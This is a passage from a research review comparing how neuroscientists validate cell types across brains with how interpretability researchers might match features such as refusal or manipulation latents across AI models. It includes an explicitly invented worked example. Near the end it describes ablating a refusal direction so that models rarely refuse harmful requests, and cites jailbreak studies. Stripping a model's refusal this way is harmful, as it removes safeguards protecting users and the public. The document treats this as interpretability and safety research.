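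The approach also settled whether the motor cortex has a layer 4, as the sensory cortex does. Anatomists traditionally held that it does not. Callaway and colleagues found neurons between layers 2/3 and 5 that expressed genes typical of layer 4. Their dendrites were simple and lacked the tufts of layer 2/3 neurons, and their axons ran mostly upward into layer 2/3, as those of layer 4 neurons do in sensory areas. Together, these properties are strong evidence that the motor cortex has a layer 4, though any one of them could have had another explanation.

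A modality can also fail to show a division that exists. Some ET neurons project to the medulla, part of the brainstem, and others do not. Their dendrites look alike, so a researcher who looked only at local shape would put them all in one type. Gene expression separates them, and Callaway and colleagues confirmed the division using mice engineered to label neurons that express one marker gene or the other. Labelled axons reached the medulla in only one of the two groups. A null result in one modality is therefore weak evidence against a division unless that modality can detect the relevant differences.

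The main drawback of using gene expression as the anchor is that it misses some of the wiring. Each cluster of IT neurons projected to several regions, and each region received axons from several clusters, so a neuron's gene-expression type is often not enough to predict where its axon goes. Neighbouring areas of cortex also share most of their gene-expression types, although their connections differ. Callaway and colleagues suggest that some connections result from chance events during development, or from later experience, that have left no trace in the adult cell's gene expression. A scientist who wants to predict the effect of silencing a group of neurons may need this missing information about their connections.

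### Types from one brain as predictions about another

Even when all the modalities group the neurons in one brain the same way, the grouping may be peculiar to that animal. Fruit fly researchers could test for this because they have connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections made with electron microscopes. The first large connectome of an adult fly, called the hemibrain, covers about half the brain of one female. Researchers divided its neurons into 5,235 types by shape, then split some of these further by their connections.

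Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared these types with FlyWire, a connectome of another female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons. They treated each hemibrain type as a prediction that both hemispheres of the second brain would contain a distinct group of neurons with the same properties. They estimate that 99% of individual hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. The types did much worse:

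| Result for the hemibrain type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not re-identified | 1,651 | 32% |

Finding a good match for every member of a group is therefore much easier than confirming the group. Schlegel and colleagues re-identified only 14% of the extra types that came from splitting by connections, the lowest rate of all.

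Some matches failed because the edge of the hemibrain cuts through neurons and removes parts that would have identified them. More often, several hemibrain types were so similar that a FlyWire neuron matched two of them, and each of those matched further neurons, forming a chain. Matching features by similarity above a threshold has the same problem, because feature A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. When Schlegel and colleagues clustered the neurons of both brains together, the clusters often split neurons of one hemibrain type and combined neurons of different types. They conclude that most of the missing types are not robust to differences between individuals, but note that a negative result is hard to prove.

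They therefore propose a definition that builds the comparison in. Neurons belong to one type if each of them resembles the members of some group in a second brain more closely than it resembles any neighbour in its own. In practice, they cluster the neurons of three hemispheres together, the hemibrain and FlyWire's left and right, and look for the smallest clusters that meet two criteria:

1. The cluster contains neurons from all three hemispheres.
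2. It contains roughly the same number from each.

To see why balance matters, suppose one hemisphere has six similar neurons, three of which have an extra branch. A researcher with only that hemisphere might define two types. But if only one of the six corresponding neurons has the branch in a second hemisphere, and none do in a third, the cluster of branched neurons has three, one and zero members. It fails both criteria, so the neurons stay together as one type.

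The hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons in each hemisphere. Their shapes put them all in one group, but their connections divide them into two, each with equal numbers from the three hemispheres, so Schlegel and colleagues recommend splitting the type. The split is justified because the same difference in connections appears in every hemisphere. Connections alone would not have been enough, given how few of the connection-based types from one hemisphere survived comparison with the others.

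The balance criterion works well for flies because their neuron counts are so regular. Of the types that Schlegel and colleagues validated, 59% had a single neuron per hemisphere. But one kind of Kenyon cell, a neuron involved in odour memory, is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain, possibly because the larvae ate different food. A strict balance rule would reject this type, although nobody doubts that it exists in both brains.

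Schlegel and colleagues also found that merging groups later can't always correct a classification, which weakens a common argument for splitting groups in doubtful cases. The makers of the hemibrain had split doubtful groups on the assumption that later researchers could merge them. When Schlegel and colleagues reclassified 897 neurons of the fan-shaped body, a region involved in navigation, they got 114 types instead of 146. About 44% of the new types corresponded to one old type, and 23% were simple splits or merges. The remaining 33% recombined neurons from several old types, and merging can't repair these cases because the old boundaries were in the wrong places.

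They recommend using at least three hemispheres, including a comparison between brains. The two hemispheres of one fly are not fully independent, because some variation affects both sides. When they defined types from FlyWire's two hemispheres and then added the hemibrain, 70% of the types stayed the same or needed only simple merges and splits. Interpretability researchers face the same lack of independence when they compare several fine-tunes of one checkpoint.

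Researchers match neurons by shape first, because shape is a robust guide, if sometimes an imprecise one. They compare connections second, because they can't tell whether two neurons in different brains have the same partners until they have matched the partners. Weak connections are also unreliable. A connection between two types that consists of a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere, while connections of more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. Neurons that release different neurotransmitters or come from different stem cells can't belong to the same type, however similar they are otherwise.

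### Scoring a match against its closest rival

For gene expression, the datasets are too large to inspect by eye, and laboratories differ in equipment and procedure. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, introduced a method called MetaNeighbor, which tests whether a type defined in one dataset helps to find the same type in another:

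1. Correlate the gene expression of every cell in one dataset with that of every cell in the other.
2. Hide the labels of the second dataset, and score each of its cells by how much of its similarity is to cells of the type in question.
3. Restore the labels and compute the AUROC for a candidate type in the second dataset, with all the other cells there as the comparison group.

The last step compares cells only with others from their own dataset, so a technical difference across a whole dataset has little effect on the result. Crow and colleagues applied the method to 45 subtypes of inhibitory neuron from three studies. They required subtypes to be each other's best match, as is done with SAE latents, and to score at least 0.95. They found 11 recurring subtypes, which accounted for 24 of the 45.

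A high score can be misleading if most of the other cells are easy to rule out. Suppose the second dataset has 1,000 cells, of which 10 belong to the candidate type, 10 belong to a near twin, and 980 are very different. If the method can't distinguish the twins at all but ranks both above everything else, the AUROC is

(980 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 990 = 0.995

Against the twin alone, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Crow and colleagues found that even random sets of genes could distinguish neurons from other cells, with an average AUROC of 0.80. They recommend comparing a type with its closest alternative.

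*Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compares two atlases of the whole mouse brain, each based on more than 4 million cells. One was built from whole cells and has 5,322 clusters, while the other was built from cell nuclei alone and has 5,030. The table gives AUROCs for identifying a cluster within its own atlas from the few marker genes listed for it there, and for finding it in the other atlas from the expression of 3,534 genes.

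| Identification by | Compared with all other cells | Compared with the closest rival cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Marker genes, same atlas | 0.926–0.945 on average | 0.27–0.28 on average |
| 3,534 genes, other atlas | Above 0.95 for almost every cluster | 0.60–0.63 on average |

The marker genes did worse than guessing against the closest rival, partly because the test picks the highest-scoring of several thousand clusters as the rival. Still, in the whole-cell atlas, a cluster's own markers gave it the highest score in only 304 cases. The scores of 0.60–0.63 may be slightly too high, because the method counts the higher-scoring cluster as the match, and one of two identical clusters will usually score a little higher by chance.

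French and colleagues found 2,009 reciprocal best matches, which cover about 40% of the clusters in each atlas. The matched clusters were somewhat easier to distinguish from the clusters most similar to them, with average scores above 0.65. Matches were most common in the cerebellum, which has few cell types, and rare in the hypothalamus, which has many. A cluster without a match is not necessarily an error, because the two atlases sampled some regions more heavily than others.

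Crow and colleagues had warned that scores like these are optimistic. Researchers define the clusters by gene expression, so gene expression should be able to find them again. French and colleagues therefore checked the matches against position in the brain, which neither the clustering nor the matching had used. The centres of matched clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best matches and 3.12 mm for pairs matched by marker genes. This is stronger evidence than a higher AUROC would have been. Even so, the paper treats each cluster as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

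### The Pax6 neurons missing from mouse atlases

Comparisons between species are a harder test, because tens of millions of years of evolution separate the brains. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues, 2021) presents the census's classification across species. The researchers put the cells of all three species into one space, divided them into very small clusters, and merged these until every cluster contained cells from every species. This gave 24 types of inhibitory neuron. The procedure guarantees that each type has members in all three species, so their presence is no evidence that the type is shared. A classification test was more informative. For distinctive types, the average AUROC was 0.99 within a species and 0.88 between species. For closely related subtypes, it was 0.84 within a species and 0.50 between species,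 which is no better than chance.

Atlases of human and other primate brains include a subclass of inhibitory neurons named Pax6, after a gene, but mouse atlases don't. Either primates had evolved a new kind of neuron, or researchers had given the mouse version another name. Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, tested these explanations with MetaNeighbor on eight mouse datasets. For each mouse cluster, they found the two most similar primate subclasses and measured how well the cluster distinguished between them, which they call a one-versus-best comparison.

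Mice do have Pax6 neurons, but under three other labels. Nearly all mouse clusters labelled Sncg matched the primate Pax6 subclass, as did some labelled Lamp5 and some labelled Vip. In mice, these Lamp5 and Vip clusters also resembled each other more than they resembled the rest of their old subclasses, which is further evidence that they belong together.

Relying on single genes had caused much of the confusion. The gene *Sncg* is a strong marker of the mouse subclass named after it, but in primates it is more active in a different branch of inhibitory neurons. Sets of only ten marker genes were enough to recover the expected matches. No single gene defines these subclasses across species, which fits the view of cell types as clusters of properties.

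The primate Sncg subclass shows why a best match is not enough, since a search for the most similar candidate always returns something, even when no true counterpart exists. The subclass's best match in mice was a group of clusters mostly labelled Vip, but the match scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, and the mouse cells hardly expressed the primate subclass's markers. Werner and colleagues recovered the subclass in two further primate datasets, so it isn't an artefact, but in rats and tree shrews they again found only a Vip-like group. They propose that the subclass evolved in primates from an ancestor of that group.

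Data other than gene expression gave little support for the new classification. In a large set of Patch-seq recordings, the new labels explained only slightly more of the variation in firing than the old ones. Pax6 neurons fired a little faster than related subclasses, but grouping neurons by firing or by position in the brain did not recover the subclasses. Grouping them by gene expression did, even with only 25 genes. Werner and colleagues attribute this to the greater resolving power of gene expression, while noting that it had already been used to define the subclasses.

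Werner and colleagues conclude from this that, as a general rule, researchers should first show that a type replicates within the modality that defines it, across laboratories, techniques and preferably species, and only then ask how it relates to firing, position or shape. This makes sense because there is little point in asking what a group does before knowing that it will reappear. Replication can filter out errors that differ between datasets, but an error that all the datasets share will replicate as well as a real type does, just as a direction for text length could appear in every model that researchers test with the same badly chosen prompts. Werner, French and Crow all worked with Jesse Gillis, whose group developed MetaNeighbor, so checks using other groups' methods would be useful.

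### Names that record the evidence

The Pax6 case began with names, which cause trouble in other cases too. Callaway and colleagues adopted the name "ET" because many of the cells usually called "pyramidal tract neurons" send no axon into that tract. Other names, such as "interneuron 1", mean nothing outside the paper that introduced them.

Miller and colleagues at the Allen Institute proposed a system that separates a type's identity from its name. Each classification gets an identifier made from its date, such as CCN201910120, and each group of cells within it gets its own, such as CS201910120_1. They call the clusters "provisional cell types". A group can have a preferred name, usually the one in the original paper, and at most one "aligned" name, which marks it as the counterpart of groups in other classifications. The record also lists who assigned each name and cites the source. If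 someone later reclassifies the cells, the new classification gets new identifiers, and readers of older papers can still find out which cells a name referred to.

A reference shows where a cell type's name came from but not which tests support it. *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data* (Ray, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer format for a consortium of more than 700 researchers building atlases of the human, primate and mouse brain. The format stores the evidence for each cell type alongside the data, annotations and links to standard vocabularies. According to Ray and colleagues, earlier standards for annotating single cells had no formal way to track versions of a classification, add new types or record evidence.

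For AI models, such a record would identify a latent by its model, layer, dictionary and training run, and mark "deception" as a provisional name. It would list separately whether the latent's activations matched, whether its probe transferred and whether steering had the same effect. This would make it harder to cite a latent's name as though it were a test result.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

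The methods above that concern the logic of matching transfer best to AI models. Comparing a candidate with its closest rival makes as much sense for a deception latent and a role-play latent as for two kinds of neuron. Treating a group found in one brain as a prediction about the next also carries over to models. Other methods depend on facts about cells that have no equivalent in models.

Researchers who disagree about fly cell types can still agree that a particular neuron is one cell, and argue only about how to group it with others. With features, the things to be grouped depend partly on the extraction method. Retraining an SAE replaces some of its latents, and different contrast prompts can produce quite different directions. The balance criterion therefore doesn't carry over directly. If one model has three latents for bomb-making and another has one, this may be because their SAE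 dictionaries differ in size.

Flies also share most of their genome and a common plan of development. Schlegel and colleagues traced most neurons of the central brain to about 120 stem cells on each side, and found all 119 lineages expected from earlier work. Because of this shared development, researchers can expect a neuron in one fly to have a counterpart in the next, and can use its lineage to check the match without relying on adult shape or wiring. Even mice and humans inherited their neurons from a common ancestor. Two models from different companies usually have no common ancestor, so any shared features must come from similar data, tasks and training methods. Failing to find a counterpart is therefore less surprising in models than in animals.

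Models are much easier to study in other respects. Patch-seq gives a researcher one chance with each neuron, and about half the neurons in Scala and colleagues' analysis have no reconstructed shape. A connectome shows the wiring of a dead brain but not its activity. In an open model, a researcher can record every activation on any text, test the same latent's activity, relations to other latents and steering effect, and repeat the experiment exactly. She can also see how a feature formed if the developer saved training checkpoints.

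Researchers can retrain a small model from a new random seed, or change one part of the training data and keep everything else the same. Biologists cannot grow the same fly again with one thing changed. Retraining the largest models is too expensive to do routinely, and outsiders usually lack access to their weights, so this advantage applies largely to smaller, open models.

Complete access to a model's activations also doesn't provide a complete list of its features. Schlegel and colleagues could rely on balanced clusters because a connectome contains all the neurons in the region it covers, so a neuron with no counterpart is informative. An SAE's dictionary can be incomplete, so if a deception latent has no counterpart in the second model's dictionary, the model may lack the feature or the SAE may have failed to learn it. A new probe on the second model can help to tell which.

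## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

A team may find that a feature from model A has a clear match in model B and its probe transfers well, but its steering direction barely works in B. The team still has to decide whether to reuse A's label, monitor or intervention. Cell censuses have written rules for such decisions, but interpretability research has no agreed equivalent.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field lacks clear principles for judging when a finding about one model extends to another. It lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: what they do, where they are, when they form during training, how they relate to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that there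 is no standardised way to audit interpretability experiments and no wide agreement on good practice. Its example is Chughtai and colleagues' account of how small networks combine permutations. A second peer-reviewed paper contradicted that account, and a third found both accounts partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed.

Existing rules cover only parts of the problem. Sadeghi and Becker's thresholds classify probing and steering transfer, but only after the features to compare have been chosen. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares whole dictionaries latent by latent, but only for SAEs at the same place in one model. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines tests and census rules researchers have used separately. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and its numerical thresholds are conventions.

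### The proposed steps

1. Fix the claim, the thresholds and the controls before seeing any results.
2. Check that each model's feature is reliable.
3. Require a reciprocal best match with a margin over the runner-up.
4. Test activation agreement, probe transfer and steering transfer separately.
5. Repeat the comparison in at least three models of different lineage.
6. Report the results as a profile, not an average.

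Stating the claim before seeing the results matters because a team can otherwise weaken it to fit them. McCann points out that if a claim misses a numerical threshold set in advance, it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

Analysts also need to fix their choices of method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences like "After Anna and Ben left the shop, Ben handed the keys to". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published code and used a fixed set of rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of these, picked at random, led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of them, was that the behaviour comes mainly from early layers. The next, from 28.5%,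 was that it comes from late layers, so two competent analysts could clearly have reached opposite conclusions. When the most influential setting, the metric for evaluating circuits, was standardised, 59.4% of pairs still led to different statements. The study covered one small model and one task, and about half of the combinations that produced a circuit used the same metric, so the exact percentages may not generalise.

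Mahale proposes accepting a statement for regulatory purposes only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible settings that produce the most common statement, and α is the tolerated share of exceptions. The same rule can apply to a verdict of sameness. Before starting, the team lists perhaps 20 variants of its analysis, with other contrast prompts, neighbouring layers, new anchor texts or new SAE seeds. With α = 0.05, at least 19 of the 20 must give the same verdict.

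To check reliability, the researcher extracts the feature several times in each model and corrects the comparison between models for the noise she finds. If the feature is an SAE latent, she can call it stable if it reappears in at least 95% of training runs, which is Gerasimov and colleagues' standard. She also needs to know that model B could have passed the tests. Sadeghi and Becker calculated a probe transfer score only if the receiving model's own probe had an AUROC of at least 0.6, and a steering score only if that model's own steering direction had an effect distinguishable from zero.

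Without such a condition, a ratio can divide one tiny effect by another. At one late layer of Gemma, the ratio was −0.94, but the effects on truthfulness were only −0.028 and 0.030, about a twentieth of the usual size. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) warns against treating overlapping confidence intervals as proof that two effects are equal, and recommends reporting the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. With 100 prompts per condition and refusal rates near 50%, the 95% interval for a difference between two rates is about ±14 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could still produce a result of "no significant difference".

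The match must be mutual and must beat the best match that the same search finds in shuffled texts. The margin over the runner-up serves the same purpose as MetaNeighbor's comparison with the closest rival. The researcher should name the likely rivals in advance. For a feature that tracks threats, these might include insults, warnings and violent fiction.

Psychologists have a similar rule for tests of personality or ability. Two measurements of the same concept should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measurements of different concepts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this rule to 56 AI benchmarks. The framework also includes a check for whether measurements of different concepts correlate only because they share a method. If A's threat probe agrees with B's insult probe as well as with B's threat probe, the agreement may come from the way the researcher wrote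 both sets of prompts.

Each test in step 4 then has three possible outcomes. Under Sadeghi and Becker's thresholds, a transfer passes if the whole confidence interval for its score lies above 0.8, fails if the whole interval lies below 0.5, and is otherwise undecided. Results will often be undecided, as they were in most of Sadeghi and Becker's own comparisons, even though they used point estimates, which are easier to classify.

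The team should compare at least three models, because if only two are compared and they disagree, nobody can tell which one is unusual. The fly researchers' rule of using three hemispheres has a similar purpose. The team should test all three pairs, since two models can each pass the similarity threshold with the third but not with each other, and check that no two models share an ancestor. The feature need not be in the same position in each network. Trott found that attention heads that attend to the previous token formed at nearly the same point in training across random seeds, but often in different layers.

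### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Same type | Every test that the claim requires passes in every pair of models |
| Same family only | In every pair, the features match each other better than anything outside a family named in advance, but the narrower claim fails or remains undecided |
| Split or merged | No single counterpart passes, but a small group of features in the other model does |
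| Not re-identified | No feature or group matches, although the controls show that the method could have found one |
| Not testable | Extraction is unreliable, a control fails, or the results are too uncertain to support any other verdict |

A family is a group of related features, such as those for threats, flattery, guilt and false urgency, all of which put pressure on a reader. Whether two features are the same type always depends on the claim fixed at the start, so they can be the same type for monitoring but only the same family for steering.

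"Not re-identified" doesn't mean absent. If a new probe works on model B's activations, the verdict applies only to B's dictionary.

Suvorikova and colleagues offer a way to recognise splits and mergers. They give each latent a weight, which is its average squared activation as a share of the dictionary's total. They distribute the weight of every latent in one dictionary over the latents of the other, so that as much as possible goes to latents active on the same texts. Each latent can receive only as much as its own weight. In two dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories, they found a pair of latents that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent seems to cover nearly everything the first does, and a good deal more.

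The method that compares activations needs only shared texts, so it should also work between models. A team could call a feature split if at least 90% of its weight goes to a small group in the other model, at least 90% of the group's weight goes back to the feature, and no single member of the group does as well. The texts have to suit the claim because the fractions can depend on them. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about animals with stories about families, the fractions differed significantly in 91 of 120 tests. They also warn that the fractions do not show that two latents mean the same thing or have equal effects, so the group still has to pass the other tests.

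### Three common conflicts

| Conflict | Likely causes | Next test | Verdict if nobody can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels agree, activations do not | The label is too broad, or a narrower latent has absorbed part of one feature | Compare both latents on groups of near misses, then look for a split | Same family only, if the family-level match holds; otherwise not testable |
| Probe transfers, steering fails | The map is poor, or B represents the property but doesn't use it in that direction | Steer B with its own direction, then refit the map on more suitable texts | Same type for monitoring, same family only for intervention |
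| Effect matches, mechanism differs | The models compute the feature differently, and steering bypasses that step | Find inputs on which the two mechanisms should behave differently | Same type for steering on the tested inputs, same family only for a safety argument |

When labels and activations disagree, the activations are the better guide, because a labelling model usually sees only the texts on which a latent is strongest. They also limit how similar the latents' effects can be. Suvorikova and colleagues measure the effect of a latent by removing it and recording how the model's outputs change on each text. If the outputs respond linearly, and in the same way on every text, then

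similarity of effects = similarity of activations × cosine between the output changes

Since a cosine is at most 1, two latents with an activation similarity of 0.3 can't have effects more similar than 0.3. The proof concerns one model, but the same algebra applies to two models that share an output vocabulary. The limit doesn't apply to steering, which adds the direction to every text, whether or not the latent would have been active. A good steering result therefore can't make up for low activation similarity when the claim is that two latents do the same thing in ordinary use.

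If a probe transfers but steering fails, the team should first test B's own steering direction. If that fails too, the experiment provides no evidence about transfer, and the steering claim can't be tested. If it works, the team should check the map next, especially if the map explains less than 0.8 times as much variance in texts about the feature as in neutral ones, which is Sadeghi and Becker's threshold.

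The remaining possibility is that model B represents the property without using it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) examined six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training on four families of tasks, and concluded that representations become readable before they become causal. A model with less training could therefore pass a probe test but fail a steering test for a feature it would later use. Where checkpoints exist, a researcher can check this by repeating both tests at several of them.

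Similar intervention effects in different models are weak evidence that the models share a mechanism. *Planning or Improvisation?* tried to reproduce, on open models, a published experiment on how a model plans words when it writes poetry. The intervention produced a curve of the same shape as in the original, but no probe recovered the features reported there, which represent the planned word at the line break. The paper therefore claims to have reproduced the curve but not the mechanism.

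Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare mechanisms without having to describe them. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in a task, so that a variant still solves it in the same way. They then count how often a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If this share is p_A for model A and p_B for model B,

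congruence = 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|

If the two models are as close to each other as to their own variants, both shares are 0.5 and congruence is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, congruence is 0.

The test used six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count. The 600 networks that ran these programs were all at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. Congruence averaged 0.43 among the different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The intermediate score of 0.43 is what one would expect from mechanisms that belong to the same family but are not identical.

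On the same kind of sentence completion that Mahale studied, GPT-2 and Pythia models had an average congruence of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task. Making the variants for this method requires knowing which components the task does not use, and nobody knows this yet for most safety features.

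### Errors made by different ways of combining tests

| Rule | Typical false match | Typical missed match |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor test decides | Features that differ only in ways the anchor cannot detect | Few, if the anchor is reliable |
| All tests must pass | Rare, unless the tests share a confound | Many, because errors accumulate |
| Joint clustering of all models' features | Matches that the clustering itself creates | Few, because the method favours shared groups |

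The cell census of the motor cortex used gene expression as its reference for classifying cells and missed much of the wiring. If interpretability researchers matched features only by whether their activations agree, they would similarly miss differences in what the features do.

Requiring every test to pass prevents this but rejects many real matches. Suppose a shared feature passes each test 90% of the time and the errors are independent. It then passes all four tests (the match and the three in step 4) 66% of the time, and all four in each of three pairs of models only 28% of the time. The requirement also makes false matches rare, because a different feature that passes each test by mistake 20% of the time passes all four only 0.16% of the time. But if the errors aren't independent, for example because text length drives all four results, the rate of false matches can stay near 20%.

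Joint clustering can itself create the agreement found between models. Ognev and colleagues saw this in SPARC. Its latents correlated across models more strongly than SharedSAE's when they were selected jointly for all the models, but less strongly when they were selected separately for each model. A joint dictionary is a good source of candidates, but the evidence for a match should come from measurements that weren't used to form the groups.

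The best compromise is probably to use activation agreement to find candidates, because it takes little compute and doesn't require a map between the models, and then to require only the tests that the claim depends on. This leaves fewer chances to reject a real match, without relying on activation agreement for questions it can't settle.

### How strict to be

The right strictness depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that reusing a result saves b if the features are the same and costs c if they are not. If the probability that they are the same is p, reuse pays off when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

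p > c / (b + c)

If correcting a wrong label takes as much work as a right one saves, the probability p that the label is right need only exceed 0.5. If the loss from a mistake is 99 times the saving from reuse, p must exceed 0.99. None of the tests produces such a probability, so the formula is only a guide to how much stricter the standard should be for one use than for another.

A reciprocal match and activation agreement are enough to reuse a label. The tolerance α can be 0.20, the loosest of the three that Mahale considered, because someone will probably notice a wrong label and correct it. A monitor also needs a good probe transfer score on labelled texts from the receiving model, and an intervention needs steering transfer. An α of 0.10 seems reasonable for both.

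A safety argument should meet the strictest tolerance, 0.05, and include evidence about the mechanism. Its conclusions cover situations that nobody has tested, so an error may go unnoticed until it does harm. Few teams could supply that evidence at present, so the verdict for this use will usually be "same family only" or "not testable".

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A team has found a latent for false urgency in model A. It activates on messages like "Your account closes in ten minutes, pay now", and suppressing it makes A write fewer manipulative messages. The team wants to reuse this intervention in models B and C, which come from different companies and were not derived from a common model. It claims that the feature has the same effect in all three models.

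Before starting, the team names the family as manipulative pressure, which includes threats, guilt and flattery as well as false urgency. It tolerates exceptions in 10% of 20 variants of the analysis. Repeated extractions give reliabilities of 0.90 in model A, 0.85 in B and 0.80 in C. In all three pairs of models, the latents for false urgency are each other's best match.

The table gives the lower of the two directions' scores for each transfer test. The margins are differences in correlation, and the steering scores already exclude the effect of a random direction.

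| Test | Needed to pass | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match: margin over the best rival outside the family | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Match: margin over the best rival inside the family | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Activation agreement, corrected for reliability | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probe transfer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Steering transfer | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

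To keep the example short, assume that every confidence interval lies on the same side of the thresholds as the figure in the table. The pair A and B passes every test. Both pairs that include C fail the same two tests, because C's latent for false urgency is hardly a better match than its latent for threats, and because steering transfers badly.

The team then checks whether something other than a difference in the feature could explain the disagreement. C's own direction reduces manipulative messages by 30 percentage points and a random one by 2, so the effect is possible in C. The maps fit texts about manipulation almost as well as neutral texts. The remaining explanation is that C's feature is different. The good probe score doesn't contradict this, because the test compared urgent messages with neutral ones, and a latent for threats would also have distinguished many of those. The test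 should have included threats without a deadline.

The verdict for the three models is "same family only", and 18 of the 20 variants agree, just enough to meet the tolerance. Averaging the last three rows of the table would have given 0.73, which looks like a fairly good match despite the steering failures. The team can reuse the family's label in all three models and try A's intervention in B, but it has to develop and test a separate intervention for C.

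### The record of a verdict

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues cite guidelines from biology, medicine and software engineering as precedents. MIAME, from biology, lists the minimum information that researchers must report about an experiment on gene activity so that others can interpret and repeat it. GRADE, from medicine, is a system for rating how certain evidence is. A record for AI features needs both a similar list of required information and a rating of how certain the evidence is.

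*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks authors to state what kind of evidence they have, which alternative explanations would fit it equally well, and how far the claim extends. The paper had language models rate 186 interpretability claims, and four of the raters judged that 34% to 51% of the claims went beyond what the methods behind them could support. The raters agreed only moderately, so these shares are rough. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that papers should disclose the assumptions their causal claims depend on.

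The exact model files matter as well. *Lagged Coupling* checked a digital fingerprint of every file before using it, and this revealed a corrupted set of checkpoints for one of the six models. For the invented example, the record could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provisional name | False urgency (family: manipulative pressure) |
| Features | A: layer 16, latent 4181; B: layer 20, latent 977; C: layer 24, latent 12640; with the SAE, training seed and file fingerprint for each |
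| Lineage | No common ancestor detected |
| Claim and use | Same effect under steering in all three models, in order to reuse A's intervention |
| Plan | Thresholds, rivals, controls and 20 variants, dated before the first test; no later changes |
| Reliability | A 0.90, B 0.85, C 0.80, over new prompts and seeds |
| Lowest result in any pair | Margin outside family 0.28; margin inside family 0.02; activation agreement 0.73; probe transfer 0.84; steering transfer 0.38 |
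| Verdict | Same family only (18 of 20 variants); A and B alone pass every test |
| Not tested | Mechanism; languages other than English; messages written to evade detection |
| Alternative explanation | C may have one feature for threats and urgency together |
| Next test | Look for a merger in C, using threats without deadlines and deadlines without threats |

In a paper, the team could write: "Models A, B and C share a family of features for manipulative pressure. Steering the false-urgency feature has similar effects in A and B but not in C, and we did not compare mechanisms." If someone retrains C's SAE, the new latent gets its own record.

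## Worked case: refusal

The phrase "the refusal direction" dates to 2024, when Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They applied the same method to a wide range of open chat models. The method computes the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then keeps the candidate direction that best controls refusal. In each model, they found a single direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made the model rarely refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

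This result is about each model separately. Any model that refuses harmful requests must have internal states that differ between the requests it refuses and those it answers, and the recipe searches for whatever best controls that difference. Its success in different models is therefore weak evidence that they implement refusal in the same way. It does show that one direction is enough to control refusal in each model, which might not have been true.

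The search can also hide variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied the recipe to twelve one-billion-parameter models. They started with three pretrained models that differed only in random seed, and made four versions of each by running the same safety training with the examples in different orders. The recipe scored 112 combinations of layer and token position per model. No combination passed its quality filters in all twelve models, and in five models none passed until the researchers dropped a filter.

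### Several refusal directions in one model

Before matching a feature between models, a researcher needs to know which feature she means in each one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusing hate speech or help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or assumed it had a body. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. The directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and most of the others formed a second.

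These cosines matter for reliability too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled the prompts used to compute refusal directions in three models, and the cosines between the resulting directions mostly stayed above 0.9. But the resampling kept the kind of request fixed. If "refusal" is supposed to cover every kind of request, the choice of kind is interchangeable too, and the within-model reliability is nearer 0.4–0.6. A cosine of 0.5 between two models' refusal directions, after mapping, would then be about as high as anyone could expect.

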